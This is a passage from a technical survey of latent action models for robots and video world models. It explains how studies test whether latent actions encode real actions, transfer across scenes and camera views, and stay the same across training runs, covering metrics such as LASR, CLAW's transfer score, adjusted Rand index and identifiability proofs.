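Asking for displacements removes the advantage of seeing the arm's position, but the displacement may itself be predictable. Skilled operators tend to do the same thing in the same situation, and many tasks follow a regular timetable. Zhou, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Gain*, designed the Latent Action Support Ratio (LASR) in November 2026 to account for both. It compares three predictors that have the same form, training procedure and target, but different inputs:

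- the robot's current state, such as its joint positions
- the state and the latent action
- the state and a non-action control, such as how much of the episode has passed

The researcher fits each predictor on training episodes. If there are several candidate controls, separate validation episodes determine which one predicts best. All three predictors then face the same test episodes, and their errors give the ratio

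LASR = E(state + latent) / min{E(state), E(state + control)}

A score below 1 means that the latent action helped more than either alternative. Zhou and colleagues calculate a score for every combination of target and test set. GeoLASR is the geometric mean of these scores and describes typical performance. WorstLASR is the highest score, so it is below 1 only if the latent action helped more than either alternative for every combination.

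As an invented example, suppose a robot's gripper usually closes halfway through an episode, so elapsed time is a good clue to when it will close. The errors for two targets are:

| Target | State | State and latent action | State and elapsed time | LASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm movement | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.35 = 0.80 |
| Gripper opening | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.45 = 1.04 |

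WorstLASR is 1.04, which is a fail, even though the geometric mean, √(0.80 × 1.04) or about 0.91, looks like a pass. The latent action improved the gripper prediction from 0.50 to 0.47, but a clock would have improved it more. An interpreter could reasonably say that this latent action carries information about the arm, but should not claim the same about the gripper.

The test also needs a positive control, to show that it can detect an action when one is present. Zhou and colleagues put the recorded action in place of the latent action and require a WorstLASR below 1. This could fail for a good reason. For the best possible predictors, the benefit of adding any variable z to the state S is

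E(S) − E(S, z) = average of ‖m(S, z) − m(S)‖²

where m is the best prediction from the variables in brackets. If the state fully determines what the robot does, the two predictions are always equal, and even the recorded action scores 1. The recordings then can't show whether a latent action contains the real one.

### What LASR found

Zhou and colleagues first took 2,048 transitions from 49 demonstrations by ALOHA, a two-armed robot. They chose half of the transitions to include similar states in which the robot had acted differently, which makes the state a weaker guide to the action. They tested how well each model predicted the recorded action and the change in the robot's state, using five test sets for each target, so every model received ten scores. The two candidate controls were elapsed time and the episode's identity. Elapsed time was stronger in all ten comparisons, but the episode's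 identity can't help much when the test episodes are new.

Their second dataset isolates the action better. In a simulator, they saved 515 situations from five tasks and tried four actions from each situation. The four branches begin with the same state and picture, so neither can be used to predict which action followed. They also reduced every latent action to eight numbers so that differences in size would not affect the comparison.

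| Input | ALOHA, GeoLASR | ALOHA, WorstLASR | Simulator, GeoLASR | Simulator, WorstLASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLA | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.688 | 0.719 |
| LaWAM | 0.891 | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| LAPA | 0.922 | 0.966 | 0.831 | 0.849 |
| UniVLA | 1.009 | 1.077 | 1.010 | 1.049 |
| MVP-LAM | 1.095 | 1.157 | 0.988 | 0.993 |
| Recorded action | 0 | 0.174 | about 0 | 0.002 |

The first five rows are latent action models for robots. DiLA, LaWAM and LAPA pass on both datasets, though LAPA's latent action reduces the typical ALOHA error by only 8 per cent compared with the better alternative. UniVLA fails on both, and MVP-LAM passes narrowly in the simulator. The recorded action predicts itself almost perfectly, so its GeoLASR is close to zero, because a few scores near zero are enough to bring a geometric mean close to zero. Its WorstLASR of 0.174 is more informative.

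To check the ranking, Zhou and colleagues used the probe to turn each simulator latent action into a robot command, ran the command from the saved situation, and tested whether the result matched the right branch out of four. Guessing would give 25 per cent. DiLA reached 65.6 per cent, LAPA 50.4, LaWAM 48.6, MVP-LAM 26.8 and UniVLA 25.4, the same order as GeoLASR. This check shows that the predicted commands work in practice, but it doesn't rule out a fault in the probe because it relies on the same kind of probe.

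In one set of 50 comparisons, adding the latent action to the state reduced the error in 20, but in 8 of those the non-action control had an even lower error. Without that control, all 20 would have counted as successes.

The form of the latent action also affects the score. Zhou and colleagues compressed DiLA's 256 numbers to 16 in two ways. On ALOHA, principal component analysis gave a GeoLASR of 0.954, and a small network trained with action labels gave 0.849. Neither method can add information about the action, but the network kept more of what a linear predictor can use. Replacing the linear predictor with a nonlinear one lowered LAPA's simulator score from 0.831 to 0.763, so LAPA's latent action contained some information about the real action that the linear predictor missed.

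### Passing without describing an action

Pooling the five simulator tasks hides a failure on peg insertion, where DiLA scored 1.015, LAPA 1.214 and LaWAM 1.312. The failure does not show up in WorstLASR, which takes the worst combination of target and test set, because each test set mixed all the tasks. An interpreter who cares about a particular kind of movement should calculate the ratio for it separately.

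The result also depends on which controls the researcher thinks to include. On ALOHA, the state contains joint readings but no image. A latent action could therefore predict the real action better than the state does by encoding only where objects are in the current frame, not how anything moves. The simulator dataset rules this out because its branches share the same current frame, so its scores are stronger evidence.

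A latent action can pass even the LASR test by encoding the result of the action. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the latent action with features of the next frame, those features narrowly passed all ten comparisons, with a GeoLASR of 0.985. A latent action that copied the target would score 0. LASR therefore can't replace a leakage test.

In another experiment, the team kept the starting frame and the action the same but moved an object in the final frame. All 320 of DiLA's latent actions changed, and its GeoLASR rose from 0.744 to 0.989. Moving the camera instead raised the score only to 0.763. DiLA's latent actions evidently describe where objects end up as well as what the robot did.

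### Probe scores and robot success

Developers often use probes to choose between latent action models, because training a policy on each one is expensive. Bu and colleagues tested whether this works. They compared linear and nonlinear probe scores with two measures of how well the forward model predicts the next frame. One of these is

MSE gain = (error of copying the present frame − error of the prediction) / error of copying the present frame

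If copying the present frame gives an error of 0.010 and the model's prediction gives 0.004, the gain is 0.6. The other measure, SSIM gain, makes the same comparison using structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images. The team calculated all four measures for 21 versions of LAPO's method with different types and strengths of bottleneck, then measured how often the resulting policies succeeded at robot tasks.

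All four measures tended to rise with success, but the two prediction gains tracked it more consistently than the probes. None reliably identified the best model. Bu and colleagues recommend using them only to discard weak candidates before testing the rest on robot tasks.

This result does not make prediction gain a better measure of the real action. The 21 versions shared one basic design but differed in their bottlenecks, and a bottleneck that is too tight harms both prediction and control. The videos also came from robot benchmarks, where the robot causes most of the change. In footage with a busy background, a model could improve its predictions by encoding passers-by, as the experiments with distractors showed. Leakage would also raise the gain. A high gain shows that the latent action explains what changed on screen, but a probe with proper baselines is still needed to measure how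 much of that change came from the agent's action.

LASR doesn't predict robot success in detail either. Zhou and colleagues ran UniVLA's own policy through 500 simulated episodes, of which 477 succeeded. Lower GeoLASR scores are better, so a useful score would show a clearly negative correlation with success. Across 50 groups of episodes, the correlation was −0.16, with an interval from −0.60 to 0.39.

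### Useful but hard to read

A policy can learn from latent actions that a probe decodes poorly. Zhao and colleagues trained the same policy design on latent actions from LAPA and from RynnLAM, using about 1,000 hours of video for each. LAPA's displacement error was 0.93 and RynnLAM's was 0.38, but the policies performed similarly after fine-tuning on real robot actions. On LIBERO-Plus, which tests robots under altered conditions, the smaller policy succeeded in 80.2 per cent of trials with LAPA and 82.3 per cent with RynnLAM. The larger policy succeeded in 81.3 and 84.2 per cent. Two versions pretrained on recorded robot actions and measured hand movements, instead of latent actions, reached 80.5 and 82.1 per cent for the smaller policy and 83.5 and 83.6 per cent for the larger. The comparison didn't include a policy that skipped this pretraining, so it doesn't show how much the latent actions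 added, and fine-tuning may have supplied most of the skill.

UniVLA's policy gives a similar picture. Its latent action codes had a GeoLASR of 1.04, a fail, while the policy's internal features scored 0.77 and it completed 95 per cent of its tasks. The information about the robot's movement was in the network, but the test did not find it in the codes. (Zhou and colleagues had reduced each input to eight numbers, which may have removed some of what the codes carried.)

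One reason for such gaps is that a latent action describes a change in the scene, and several commands can produce the same change. Ki, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, using a simulated robot that moves a cube. For 95 per cent of the outcomes they sampled, they found at least two clearly different command sequences that led to nearly the same result.

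Suppose a gripper can reach a cup by going round the left or the right of a bottle, and the recordings contain both routes equally often. The sideways command is −1 for left and +1 for right. If the latent action encodes only the outcome, a probe that predicts the command from it does best by always predicting 0. Its error is then as large as it would be without the latent action, even though the latent action identifies the outcome exactly. A policy could still learn from this latent action to move the gripper to the cup. Zhou and colleagues test the change in the robot's state as well as the command, which helps to distinguish such a latent action from an uninformative one.

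The command may also depend on the latent action and the situation together. In the earlier example of the white dot, the border's colour determined whether code A moved the dot right or left. A linear probe can't predict the direction from the code alone, and adding the border colour doesn't help, because a linear probe can only add the two effects. A small nonlinear probe given both inputs would predict the direction perfectly, which would show that the code and the border together determine the movement, even though the code has no fixed meaning by itself.

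## Testing whether a latent action means the same in another scene

In the white-dot example, code A moves the dot right in some levels and left in others. Two early papers differ on whether this happens in real models. Bruce and colleagues found that the meaning of each Genie code "remained consistent" across different inputs. Schmidt and Jiang warned that a single LAPO latent action could correspond to different true actions in different states.

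Besides showing generated examples, Bruce and colleagues tested Genie's codes on CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly missing from its training video. They used Genie's inverse model to label videos of an expert with codes, and trained a policy to predict the expert's next code from the picture. They then used a few recordings with real actions to train an adapter, a small map from latent actions to real controls. The adapter received only the code, so a code that meant "jump" in one place and "left" in another would have produced wrong key presses. With as few as 200 labelled examples, the policy scored as well as one trained on the expert's real actions. This is good evidence that the codes are consistent within CoinRun, although the game mostly requires running right and jumping. The test also covers only the codes that the inverse model assigns, not their effects in play,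 which the dynamics model determines.

Schmidt and Jiang trained a similar adapter for the Procgen games. Fewer than 256 labelled examples were enough to match a policy trained from scratch for 4 million steps of trial and error. With more labels, performance levelled off below what LAPO reached when it was also trained by playing the game. They think this is because the adapter was not given the state in which the latent action occurred.

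They also found the reverse problem, where one true action corresponds to several latent actions. In BigFish, each true action appeared as four separate clusters of latent actions. An adapter can learn that all four clusters mean "left", but if a single latent action sometimes means "left" and sometimes "right", the adapter can't tell which without seeing the scene. The clusters were more fragmented in games such as Ninja and CoinRun, where the view follows the player, because each step reveals new scenery and the latent action has to encode some of it.

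### Why the loss allows the meaning to change

The training loss measures how well each latent action helps predict the next frame of its own clip. It doesn't compare latent actions from different clips. Suppose a game has day levels and night levels, and the inverse model swaps codes 2 and 5 at night. The forward model's input shows that it is night, so the model can undo the swap, leaving the loss unchanged. With eight codes, there are 40,320 ways to assign the night codes, all with the same loss.

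Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, prove this for any latent action model trained only on prediction error. Let I be the inverse model and F the forward model. For each type of scene c, choose any reversible relabelling of the latent actions, G_c, and define a new pair of networks:

I′(oₜ, oₜ₊₁) = G_c(I(oₜ, oₜ₊₁))

F′(oₜ, z) = F(oₜ, G_c⁻¹(z))

Within one type of scene, F′ undoes the relabelling that I′ applied, so every prediction is the same as before. If someone takes a latent action from a day level and applies it in a night level, F′ undoes the wrong relabelling, and the result is usually a different action.

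Adding noise to the latent action removes much of this freedom. In the usual design, the noise is independent for each number, so the only exact relabellings left are reordering the numbers and flipping their signs. Both can still vary between scenes, so a positive value could mean "right" outdoors and "left" indoors.

The proof shows that the loss doesn't favour consistent meanings, but training may still produce them, because one set of network weights handles every scene and a single labelling is probably easier to learn than two. The forward model can undo a relabelling only if it can tell the types of scene apart, so inconsistency is more likely between scenes that look very different.

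### Moving a probe to another camera view

Jiang and colleagues tested this with first-person and third-person views. They trained on videos of 3D-rendered scenes and city walks, without action labels, and tested on MIND, a set of game-engine recordings that include the controls. Four keys move the character forward, back, left and right, and four turn the view up, down, left and right. The two views come from different scenes but use the same eight keys.

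The team trained a linear probe to identify the key from the latent action in one view, then tested it in the other view without retraining. They scored it with macro-F1, which weights each key equally and is lowered by both missed keys and false alarms. A perfect probe scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.125 if the keys were equally common. The comparison model, AdaWorld, has continuous latent actions with a noise bottleneck.

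| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | AdaWorld | Olaf-World |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | First-person | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| First-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Third-person | Third-person | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Third-person | First-person | 0.50 | 0.59 |

Olaf-World makes the keys much easier to identify than AdaWorld does in both views and scores higher in every row, but its scores fall further when a probe trained on one view is tested on the other. From first to third person, Olaf-World's score falls by 0.19 and AdaWorld's by 0.12. From third to first person, Olaf-World's score falls by 0.24, while AdaWorld's rises slightly from a low start.

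In the second test, which needs no probe, the team averaged the latent actions for each key in each view to get a prototype. They then calculated the cosine similarity between every first-person prototype and every third-person one. If latent actions mean the same in both views, the prototype for "forward" in one view should be most similar to the prototype for "forward" in the other. Olaf-World's prototypes mostly showed this pattern, whereas AdaWorld's were similar to one another whichever keys they represented.

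However, latent actions can be consistent across views even when all the similarities are high. Suppose "left" is (10, 1) and "right" is (10, −1) in both views. Each action means the same in both views, yet the cosine similarity between "left" and "right" is 0.98 because they share a large first number. Subtracting each view's average prototype before comparing would remove this effect.

Olaf-World still confused the keys that turn the view left and right. Jiang and colleagues expected this, because these keys produce different motion on screen in first-person and third-person views. When a first-person camera turns right, the whole scene shifts left. A third-person camera usually swings around the character, who stays in place on screen while the distant background shifts left and anything between the camera and the character shifts right. The player presses the same key in both views, but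 a model given only the pictures has little evidence that the two changes are the same action.

### Giving every clip a common reference

Olaf-World's remedy is to compare each latent action with something that means the same in every clip. The team uses V-JEPA 2, the pretrained video network, and keeps it frozen. It turns each frame of a short clip into a list of features, s, averaged over the picture. Training then adds a second term to the loss:

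τ = average of (sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ) over the clip

u = h(average of the latent actions in the clip)

extra loss = 1 − cosine similarity of u and τ

Here τ is the direction in which the features changed, and h is a small network that maps latent actions into the same feature space. Since h doesn't take the video as input, it applies the same mapping in every scene. If the inverse model swapped the latent actions for "forward" and "back" at night, h's output would point the wrong way in either the day clips or the night clips, and the extra loss would rise.

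How well latent actions transfer depends on the reference they are aligned with. Aligning them with the features themselves instead of the change in features lowered the first-to-third-person transfer score from 0.63 to 0.53. In shorter training runs, VideoMAEv2, another video network, scored 0.47 on the same transfer, compared with 0.30 for V-JEPA 2. DINOv3, which processes single images, scored 0.18, little better than the 0.14 without any reference.

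The reference adds up the changes over a clip, which leaves only the difference between the last and first frames, so a turn to the left followed by an equal turn back cancels out. Jiang and colleagues also note that a single direction of change can mix the camera's motion with that of the agent, other agents and the surroundings.

Several robotics teams use paired recordings, which are also a remedy for moving backgrounds, as a common reference. *MVP-LAM* (2026) pairs two camera views of the same movement. *LAWM-3D* (2026) does the same with videos of people, which made its latent actions for the same movement more alike across views. *Learning to Act Robustly with View-Invariant Latent Actions* (2026) also uses real actions to decide which movements should match. But agreement between cameras doesn't guarantee that a latent action describes what the robot did, as MVP-LAM's poor LASR scores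 showed.

Action labels can also serve as a reference, but they may not cover new surroundings. In *OpenNWM* (2026), a navigation model trained only on action labels produced latent actions whose meanings were consistent on familiar datasets but less so on new ones. Training only on pixels transferred less well, and training on both worked best.

### Infer, apply and infer again

Most web video has no action labels, so Garrido and colleagues devised a test that doesn't need them:

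1. Infer latent actions from video A.
2. Apply them to a frame from an unrelated video, B.
3. Infer latent actions again from the generated version of B.
4. Apply these to A, and compare the result with the real video.

If the latent actions are preserved in the transfer through B, the error on A should be about the same as with the original ones. The team ran the test on Kinetics, a set of human activity videos, and RECON, a set of navigation recordings. The table gives the LPIPS error over two seconds of prediction, before and after the transfer through B.

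| Bottleneck | Kinetics, before | Kinetics, after | RECON, before | RECON, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, tight | 0.26 | 0.31 (×1.20) | 0.24 | 0.29 (×1.21) |
| Sparse, loose | 0.19 | 0.24 (×1.30) | 0.20 | 0.23 (×1.14) |
| Noisy, tight | 0.30 | 0.34 (×1.13) | 0.29 | 0.33 (×1.15) |
| Noisy, loose | 0.20 | 0.26 (×1.34) | 0.20 | 0.24 (×1.22) |
| Quantised, tight | 0.32 | 0.33 (×1.03) | 0.32 | 0.33 (×1.03) |
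| Quantised, loose | 0.27 | 0.29 (×1.07) | 0.26 | 0.27 (×1.05) |

Garrido and colleagues conclude that latent actions transfer reliably, because the error never rises by more than about a third. On Kinetics, models with looser bottlenecks lose more accuracy in the transfer but still predict better afterwards than models with tighter bottlenecks of the same type. The scene-cut test had already ruled out complete copying of the next frame, which would have let a model pass the transfer test perfectly.

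However, the cycle test can't detect the kind of inconsistency in the white-dot example. In a red level, the dot moves right and the inverse model infers code A. Applied to a blue level, A moves the dot left. The inverse model infers A again from this leftward movement in a blue level, and A moves the dot right when applied back in the red level. The error doesn't rise, although A had opposite effects in the two levels. A good result therefore shows that a latent action has an effect in the new scene that the inverse model can recognise, but not that the effect is the same.

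Training methods based on such a cycle have the same gap. In *See Once, Then Act* (2025), the forward model generates frames from a sampled code, and the inverse model learns to recover that code from them. This discourages codes with no recognisable effect, but would not by itself prevent a code from changing meaning between scenes.

Looking at the video generated in step 2 fills part of the gap. In one example, Garrido and colleagues took latent actions from a video of a man moving left and applied them to a video of a flying ball. In the generated video, the ball stopped and then moved left too.

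### CLAW's transfer score

With labelled recordings, a researcher can test directly whether a latent action has the right effect in a new scene. For their model CLAW, Ayalew and colleagues collected groups of eight transitions from different scenes in which the player had issued the same command. They applied the latent action from each scene j to every other scene k and compared the prediction with the real next frame in k. If M(j→k) is the mean squared error, the score is

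D(j→k) = [M(j→k) − M(j→j)] / [M(j→k) + M(j→j)]

averaged over all pairs of different scenes and over 200 groups. A score of 0 means that latent actions work as well in other scenes as in their own. If the error in other scenes is always three times as large, the score is 0.5.

In the white-dot example, the error is 0.01 when the dot lands in the right place and 0.03 when it doesn't. In a group of four red and four blue levels where the dot always moves right, transfers between levels of the same colour score 0 and transfers between colours score 0.5. The average is 0.29, whereas a model in which A always means "right" would score 0. Genie's controllability score and the cycle test both gave these two models identical results.

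Ayalew and colleagues call this a leakage score because they designed it to detect content from the original scene. The score also rises when a latent action contains no scenery but its meaning changes between scenes, as with the dot, so we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

CLAW tries to prevent leakage with an adversarial penalty. During training, the world model makes two predictions of the future frames, one from the first frame and the latent actions, and one from the latent actions alone. The second can succeed only if the latent actions contain information about how the future frames look. The system therefore reverses the training signal from this second prediction before it reaches the inverse model, which pushes the inverse model to make the prediction worse. The strength of the reversed signal is

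δ = 2 / (1 + e^(−10p)) − 1, up to a limit of 0.999

where p is the fraction of training completed. It starts at 0, reaches 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 halfway through. The slow start gives the world model time to learn to use the latent actions before the penalty begins to remove information from them.

The table sets the transfer scores beside Genie's controllability score for Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, and Ninja.

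| Model | Crafter, controllability (dB) | Crafter, transfer score | Ninja, controllability (dB) | Ninja, transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPO | 9.14 | 0.42 | 5.27 | 0.35 |
| AdaWorld | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.56 | 0.23 |
| CoMo | 7.43 | 0.44 | 7.32 | 0.86 |
| CLAW without the penalty | 2.47 | 0.05 | 4.34 | 0.24 |
| CLAW | 8.31 | 0.28 | 9.02 | 0.17 |

CLAW combined strong control with better transfer than LAPO or CoMo in both games. It also transferred better than they did in Climber and Jumper, but with scores of 0.51 and 0.48, its latent actions still depended heavily on the scene.

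### A latent action that the model ignores

AdaWorld has by far the best transfer score on Crafter, at 0.01, but its controllability is only 0.15 decibels. A latent action that the world model ignores always seems to transfer perfectly, so Ayalew and colleagues interpret the transfer score only alongside controllability.

Their planning results partly support this reading of the table. Using the world model to plan a route to a goal in Crafter succeeded in 27 per cent of attempts without the penalty and 68 per cent with it, although the version without the penalty had the better transfer score. But AdaWorld, whose model responded least, still succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts.

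The same problem may explain why the quantised models appeared to transfer best in the cycle test, where their error rose by a factor of only 1.03 to 1.07. They started with the highest error for their capacity, and on web video they predicted little better than a model with no latent action. When a latent action contributes little to a prediction, damaging it adds little error.

A fairer measure would be the share of the latent action's benefit that is lost. Suppose the error on Kinetics without any latent action were 0.35, an invented figure. The tight quantised model would then reduce the error by 0.03 and lose a third of that reduction (0.01) in the cycle. The loose noisy model would reduce it by 0.15 and lose 40 per cent (0.06). The two models are close on this measure, although their ratios, 1.03 and 1.34, are far apart.

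Amarnath (2026), in *Action Transfer Across Character Body Plans in Latent-Action World Models*, found the same fault in a common measure called transfer gain and proposed a replacement. Suppose a model applies a jump from one animated character to another. The two scores are

G = (E_copy − E_transfer) / (E_copy − E_own)

S = (E_wrong − E_transfer) / (E_wrong − E_own)

E_transfer is the error when the model uses the latent action from the first character's jump, and E_own is the error when it uses the one from the second character's own jump. E_copy is the error from repeating the earlier frame, and E_wrong is the average error when the model uses the first character's other actions, such as running or falling. If the model ignores its latent action, E_transfer equals E_own, so the transfer gain, G, is a perfect 1. The new score, S, is undefined in that case because the wrong actions don't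 increase the error. In a check on models trained for only one pass through the data, G was 1.00 and S was about 0.

### Tied to a place in the picture

Even a latent action with a strong, repeatable effect may not refer to a particular person or object. Garrido and colleagues took latent actions from a video of one man walking and applied them to a scene with two people. Only the person closest to where the man had been in the original video began to move. These latent actions seem to mean something like "whatever is at this position moves left".

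The team attributes this to web video lacking a body common to all the clips. The model instead learns movements relative to the camera, which every clip has. This is probably why a man's movement could transfer to a ball. It also means that a latent action labelled "the man walks left" may do nothing when the man stands on the other side of the picture.

Many demonstrations of transfer would not show whether a latent action depends on where the agent is in the picture. In *World Models as Native Latent Action Models* (2026), movements carried over from people to robots and from simulations to realistic scenes, without training for transfer. But the researchers made each new starting picture by editing the first frame of the source video, so the new agent probably stood in about the same place as the old one. A stricter test would move the agent within the starting picture, or add a second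 agent, and apply the same latent action again.

Amarnath's experiments separate movement across the screen from movement of the body. With a fixed camera, a baseline that slid the new character the same distance as the old one, without moving its limbs, scored 0.71 on S. Most trained models did no better. When the camera followed the character, which removes movement across the screen, the best model scored 0.46 on a family of animals it had not seen and 0.20 on humans.

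A linear probe could still identify the type of action from the latent action for unseen animals 66 to 86 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. A latent action can therefore be recognisable as a jump without making a new character jump well. The low scores may be partly due to timing, since the two clips could be at different stages of the action.

Across versions of O2LaF, Jiang and colleagues likewise found that a better probe score did not always bring better control of the generated video.

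### What counts as the same action

These tests use different definitions of "the same action". Two actions might match because the agent issued the same motor command, the picture changed in the same way, or the result in the world was the same. In many recordings, actions that match in one of these ways also match in the other two, but not always.

| Case | Same command | Same image motion | Same effect |
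|---|---|---|---|
| A robot moves its arm left, filmed from behind and from the front | Yes | No | Yes |
| A player presses "up" on open ground and in front of water | Yes | No | No |
| A cat and a blob jump | No | Partly | Yes |

The second case is common in Crafter. Ayalew and colleagues examined about 34,000 transitions and found that in 22 per cent of those with almost no visible change, the player had given a command other than "do nothing". Usually something had blocked the character's path. A latent action inferred from a blocked step correctly describes a character standing still, but a transfer test that groups blocked steps with successful ones by command will count that latent action as a failure to transfer.

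In generated video, a latent action can keep its visible effect but lose its connection with the command. Ayalew and colleagues applied a latent action for moving up when a character was standing below water. The real game would have blocked the move, but CLAW turned the water into sand and moved the character onto it. Olaf-World also sometimes changed or removed obstacles to complete a movement.

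Latent actions learned from video alone tend to capture visible change, because the command never appears in the data. Schmidt and Jiang point out that if a key press takes effect two frames later, the latent action will also appear two frames late. Olaf-World's reference is also a visible change, so it can't match two camera turns that look different. A second camera brings latent actions closer to movement in three dimensions, and action labels bring them closer to commands.

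An interpreter therefore has to define "the same" before choosing a test. To predict which key a player pressed, they can train a probe on one scene and test it on another, or use CLAW's score after removing the blocked moves. To predict what a latent action will do on screen, they can apply it to agents in different positions and under different cameras. None of these tests is enough to tell whether a robot picked up a cup, because the same movement can end with the cup in the gripper or still on the table.

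## Testing whether a second training run gives the same latent actions

An interpreter might spend weeks building a dictionary for a latent action model, in which code 3 lifts a robot's arm and code 7 closes its gripper. The developers then retrain the model on the same video from different random weights. The dictionary helps with the new model only if training has grouped the movements in the same way. If it hasn't, the interpreter has to start again, and a safety rule such as "pause the robot when it selects code 7" may pause it for the wrong movement.

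Statisticians call part of a model identifiable if any two models that fit ideal data perfectly must agree on it. Latent actions are often not identifiable, because a code can change meaning from scene to scene, or from one training run to another, without raising the loss.

### Renumbering and regrouping

Some differences between runs are harmless. If the second run gives the number 5 to the movements that were number 2 in the first run, the interpreter can run both models on the same clips, see which numbers correspond and correct the dictionary.

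No such correction works if the runs group the movements differently. Suppose a toy arm always moves the same distance, in any direction with equal probability, and the codebook has four codes. One run might centre its codes on up, down, left and right, and another might centre them on the four diagonals. By symmetry, both have the same prediction error. But each code in one run covers half the movements from each of two codes in the other, so even the best renumbering makes the runs agree on only half the movements. Someone who names a code "up" in the first model will find no equivalent in the second.

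The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures whether two runs form the same groups, whatever numbers they give them. It looks at every pair of clips and asks whether each run puts the two clips in the same group:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs that both runs group together. E is the number expected by chance, given the group sizes. M is the average of the total number of pairs that each run groups together.

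For example, one run might divide six clips into {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and another into {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}. Of the 15 possible pairs of clips, the first run puts 6 together and the second puts 3 together. They share none, so S = 0. By chance, they would share 6 × 3 / 15 = 1.2 pairs. M is 4.5, so the index is (0 − 1.2) / (4.5 − 1.2), or about −0.36. If the second run had also formed {1,2,3} and {4,5,6} but swapped the groups' numbers, S and M would both be 6 and the index would be exactly 1. Unrelated groupings score about 0, and the two runs of the toy arm would score about 0.33.

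### Remixing continuous latent actions

Continuous latent actions can differ between runs in many more ways. The forward model can undo any invertible map applied to them, just as it can undo a relabelling in one type of scene, so the prediction error stays the same. Suppose the two numbers in one model's latent action are movement to the right and movement upwards. Another run might learn their sum and their difference instead. Raising only the first number by 1 would then move the arm right by a half and up by a half, rather than right by 1. The first number therefore means "right" only in the original model, although both models' latent actions contain the same information.

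The linear model of latent actions has this freedom too, because its loss depends only on the product BD. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between B and D leaves that product unchanged. A noise or sparsity penalty removes some of the freedom by favouring particular axes. A model with no such penalty has no preferred axes, so the individual numbers in its latent actions may not be worth naming.

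*SCAR* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more optimistic result. It assumes that each frame shows the full state of the world, that different actions always lead to different states, and that the latent action has as many dimensions as the real one. Under these assumptions, a perfectly trained latent action is an invertible function of the real action, so it contains the same information. The proof also concludes that this function is the same in every state, but the prediction error would be just as low if the function differed between scenes.

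Some teams add a loss that makes latent actions behave like displacements, so that the latent action from frame a to frame c equals the one from a to b plus the one from b to c. A low error on this test does not show that training has found the true actions. In *Algebraic Consistency Alone Does Not Certify Temporal Structure in Latent Action Models*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the error in a simulated world with one coordinate that the agent controls and another that changes independently. They built one latent action from the change in the controlled coordinate, one from the change in the other, and one from both. All three had essentially zero error, but a probe could recover the action perfectly from the two that included the controlled coordinate and not at all from the third. In trained models, remixing the latent actions with an invertible matrix changed the error by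 less than 2 per cent. Two runs can therefore both pass this test with different axes, or even different content.

### Conditions that guarantee the same codes

Under some conditions, training does determine the groups. Lachapelle (2025), in *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, proves this for a version of LAPO whose inverse model gives each code a probability instead of choosing one outright. Training minimises

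loss = average of ‖o′ − F(o, z)‖² + βH

The system draws the code z from those probabilities. H is their entropy, which is zero when one code has a probability of 1 and rises as the probability spreads over more codes. The proof concerns the exact minimum with unlimited data. There must be at least as many codes as real actions, and the present frame and the action must fully determine the next frame. The other assumptions are:

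1. A small change in the present frame makes only a small change in an action's result.
2. Different actions always produce different next frames.
3. The frames in which an action occurs form one connected region, so a gradual path leads from any of them to any other.
4. For any two actions, there is at least one frame in which either could occur.

Each real action then has its own code, which is the same in every scene. Two runs that meet the conditions can differ only in how they number the codes and in which spare codes they leave unused.

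For example, suppose a character moves right while the scenery changes gradually from day to night. At the minimum, the entropy is zero, so at every stage the probability of code 1 for this movement is either 0 or 1. The inverse model's probabilities must vary smoothly with the frames, so they can't jump from 1 to 0, and if code 1 describes the movement by day, it must also describe it at night. "Left" and "right" can't share a code either. If they did, then in a frame where both are possible, the forward model would have to predict two different results from the same inputs, and its error could not be zero.

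The argument depends on probabilities that change smoothly, but vector quantisation rounds each output to a code, so the result can jump from one code to another. Lachapelle conjectures that these jumps allow badly behaved solutions. The paper offers the theorem as an explanation of why discrete latent actions work well in practice, but the theorem does not cover the quantisation that LAPO, Genie and LAPA use.

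### Using differences between people

Lachapelle's theorem doesn't allow for chance events. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) does, but it requires recordings that identify who is acting. In Schur's example, a video shows a television that keeps changing channel, and a viewer can't tell from the video alone whether someone is using a remote control or the set is faulty.

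Suppose the next frame shows channel 1 half of the time and channel 2 the other half. Two buttons pressed equally often would produce this pattern if they were reliable, each always giving a different channel. They would also produce it if they were unreliable, with one giving channel 1 three times in four and the other one time in four. Schur uses these figures to prove that recordings of a single person are not enough to tell these cases apart.

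Now suppose that one viewer always gets channel 1 and another always gets channel 2. The unreliable buttons can't explain this, because no mixture of them gives either channel more than three quarters of the time. In general, for a person e who sees frame o,

p(o′ | o, e) = Σₐ p(o′ | o, a) πₑ(a | o)

Here p(o′ | o, a) is the effect of action a, which is the same for everyone, and πₑ(a | o) is how often this person chooses it. Many combinations of effects and habits may fit the recordings. Schur chooses the combination whose effects are least spread out, and proves that if people's habits differ enough, this combination is the true one, apart from how the actions are numbered.

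This condition is demanding because, with only two actions, every situation must have someone who always takes one action and someone else who always takes the other. With more actions, nobody has to keep to a single action, but in every situation there must be people who never take a given action, and this must hold for each action. The method also assumes that the number of actions is known and that a person's identity affects the next frame only through their actions. The name of a video channel could serve as the identity, but a person who shakes the camera more than others would violate the last assumption.

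For a single numbering to hold everywhere, Schur also requires the situations to form one connected region and the effects of actions to vary smoothly across it. If the situations fall into separate regions, each region may have its own numbering. Failures in a few places matter less, since the actions remain identifiable elsewhere if the remaining situations are still connected.

### Where real video breaks the assumptions

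Ordinary footage violates most of these conditions. A passer-by or a flickering light changes the next frame without any action by the agent, and Lee and colleagues showed that latent actions encode such changes. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, warns that inferring an action from two states becomes unreliable when the environment is random or several actions have the same result.

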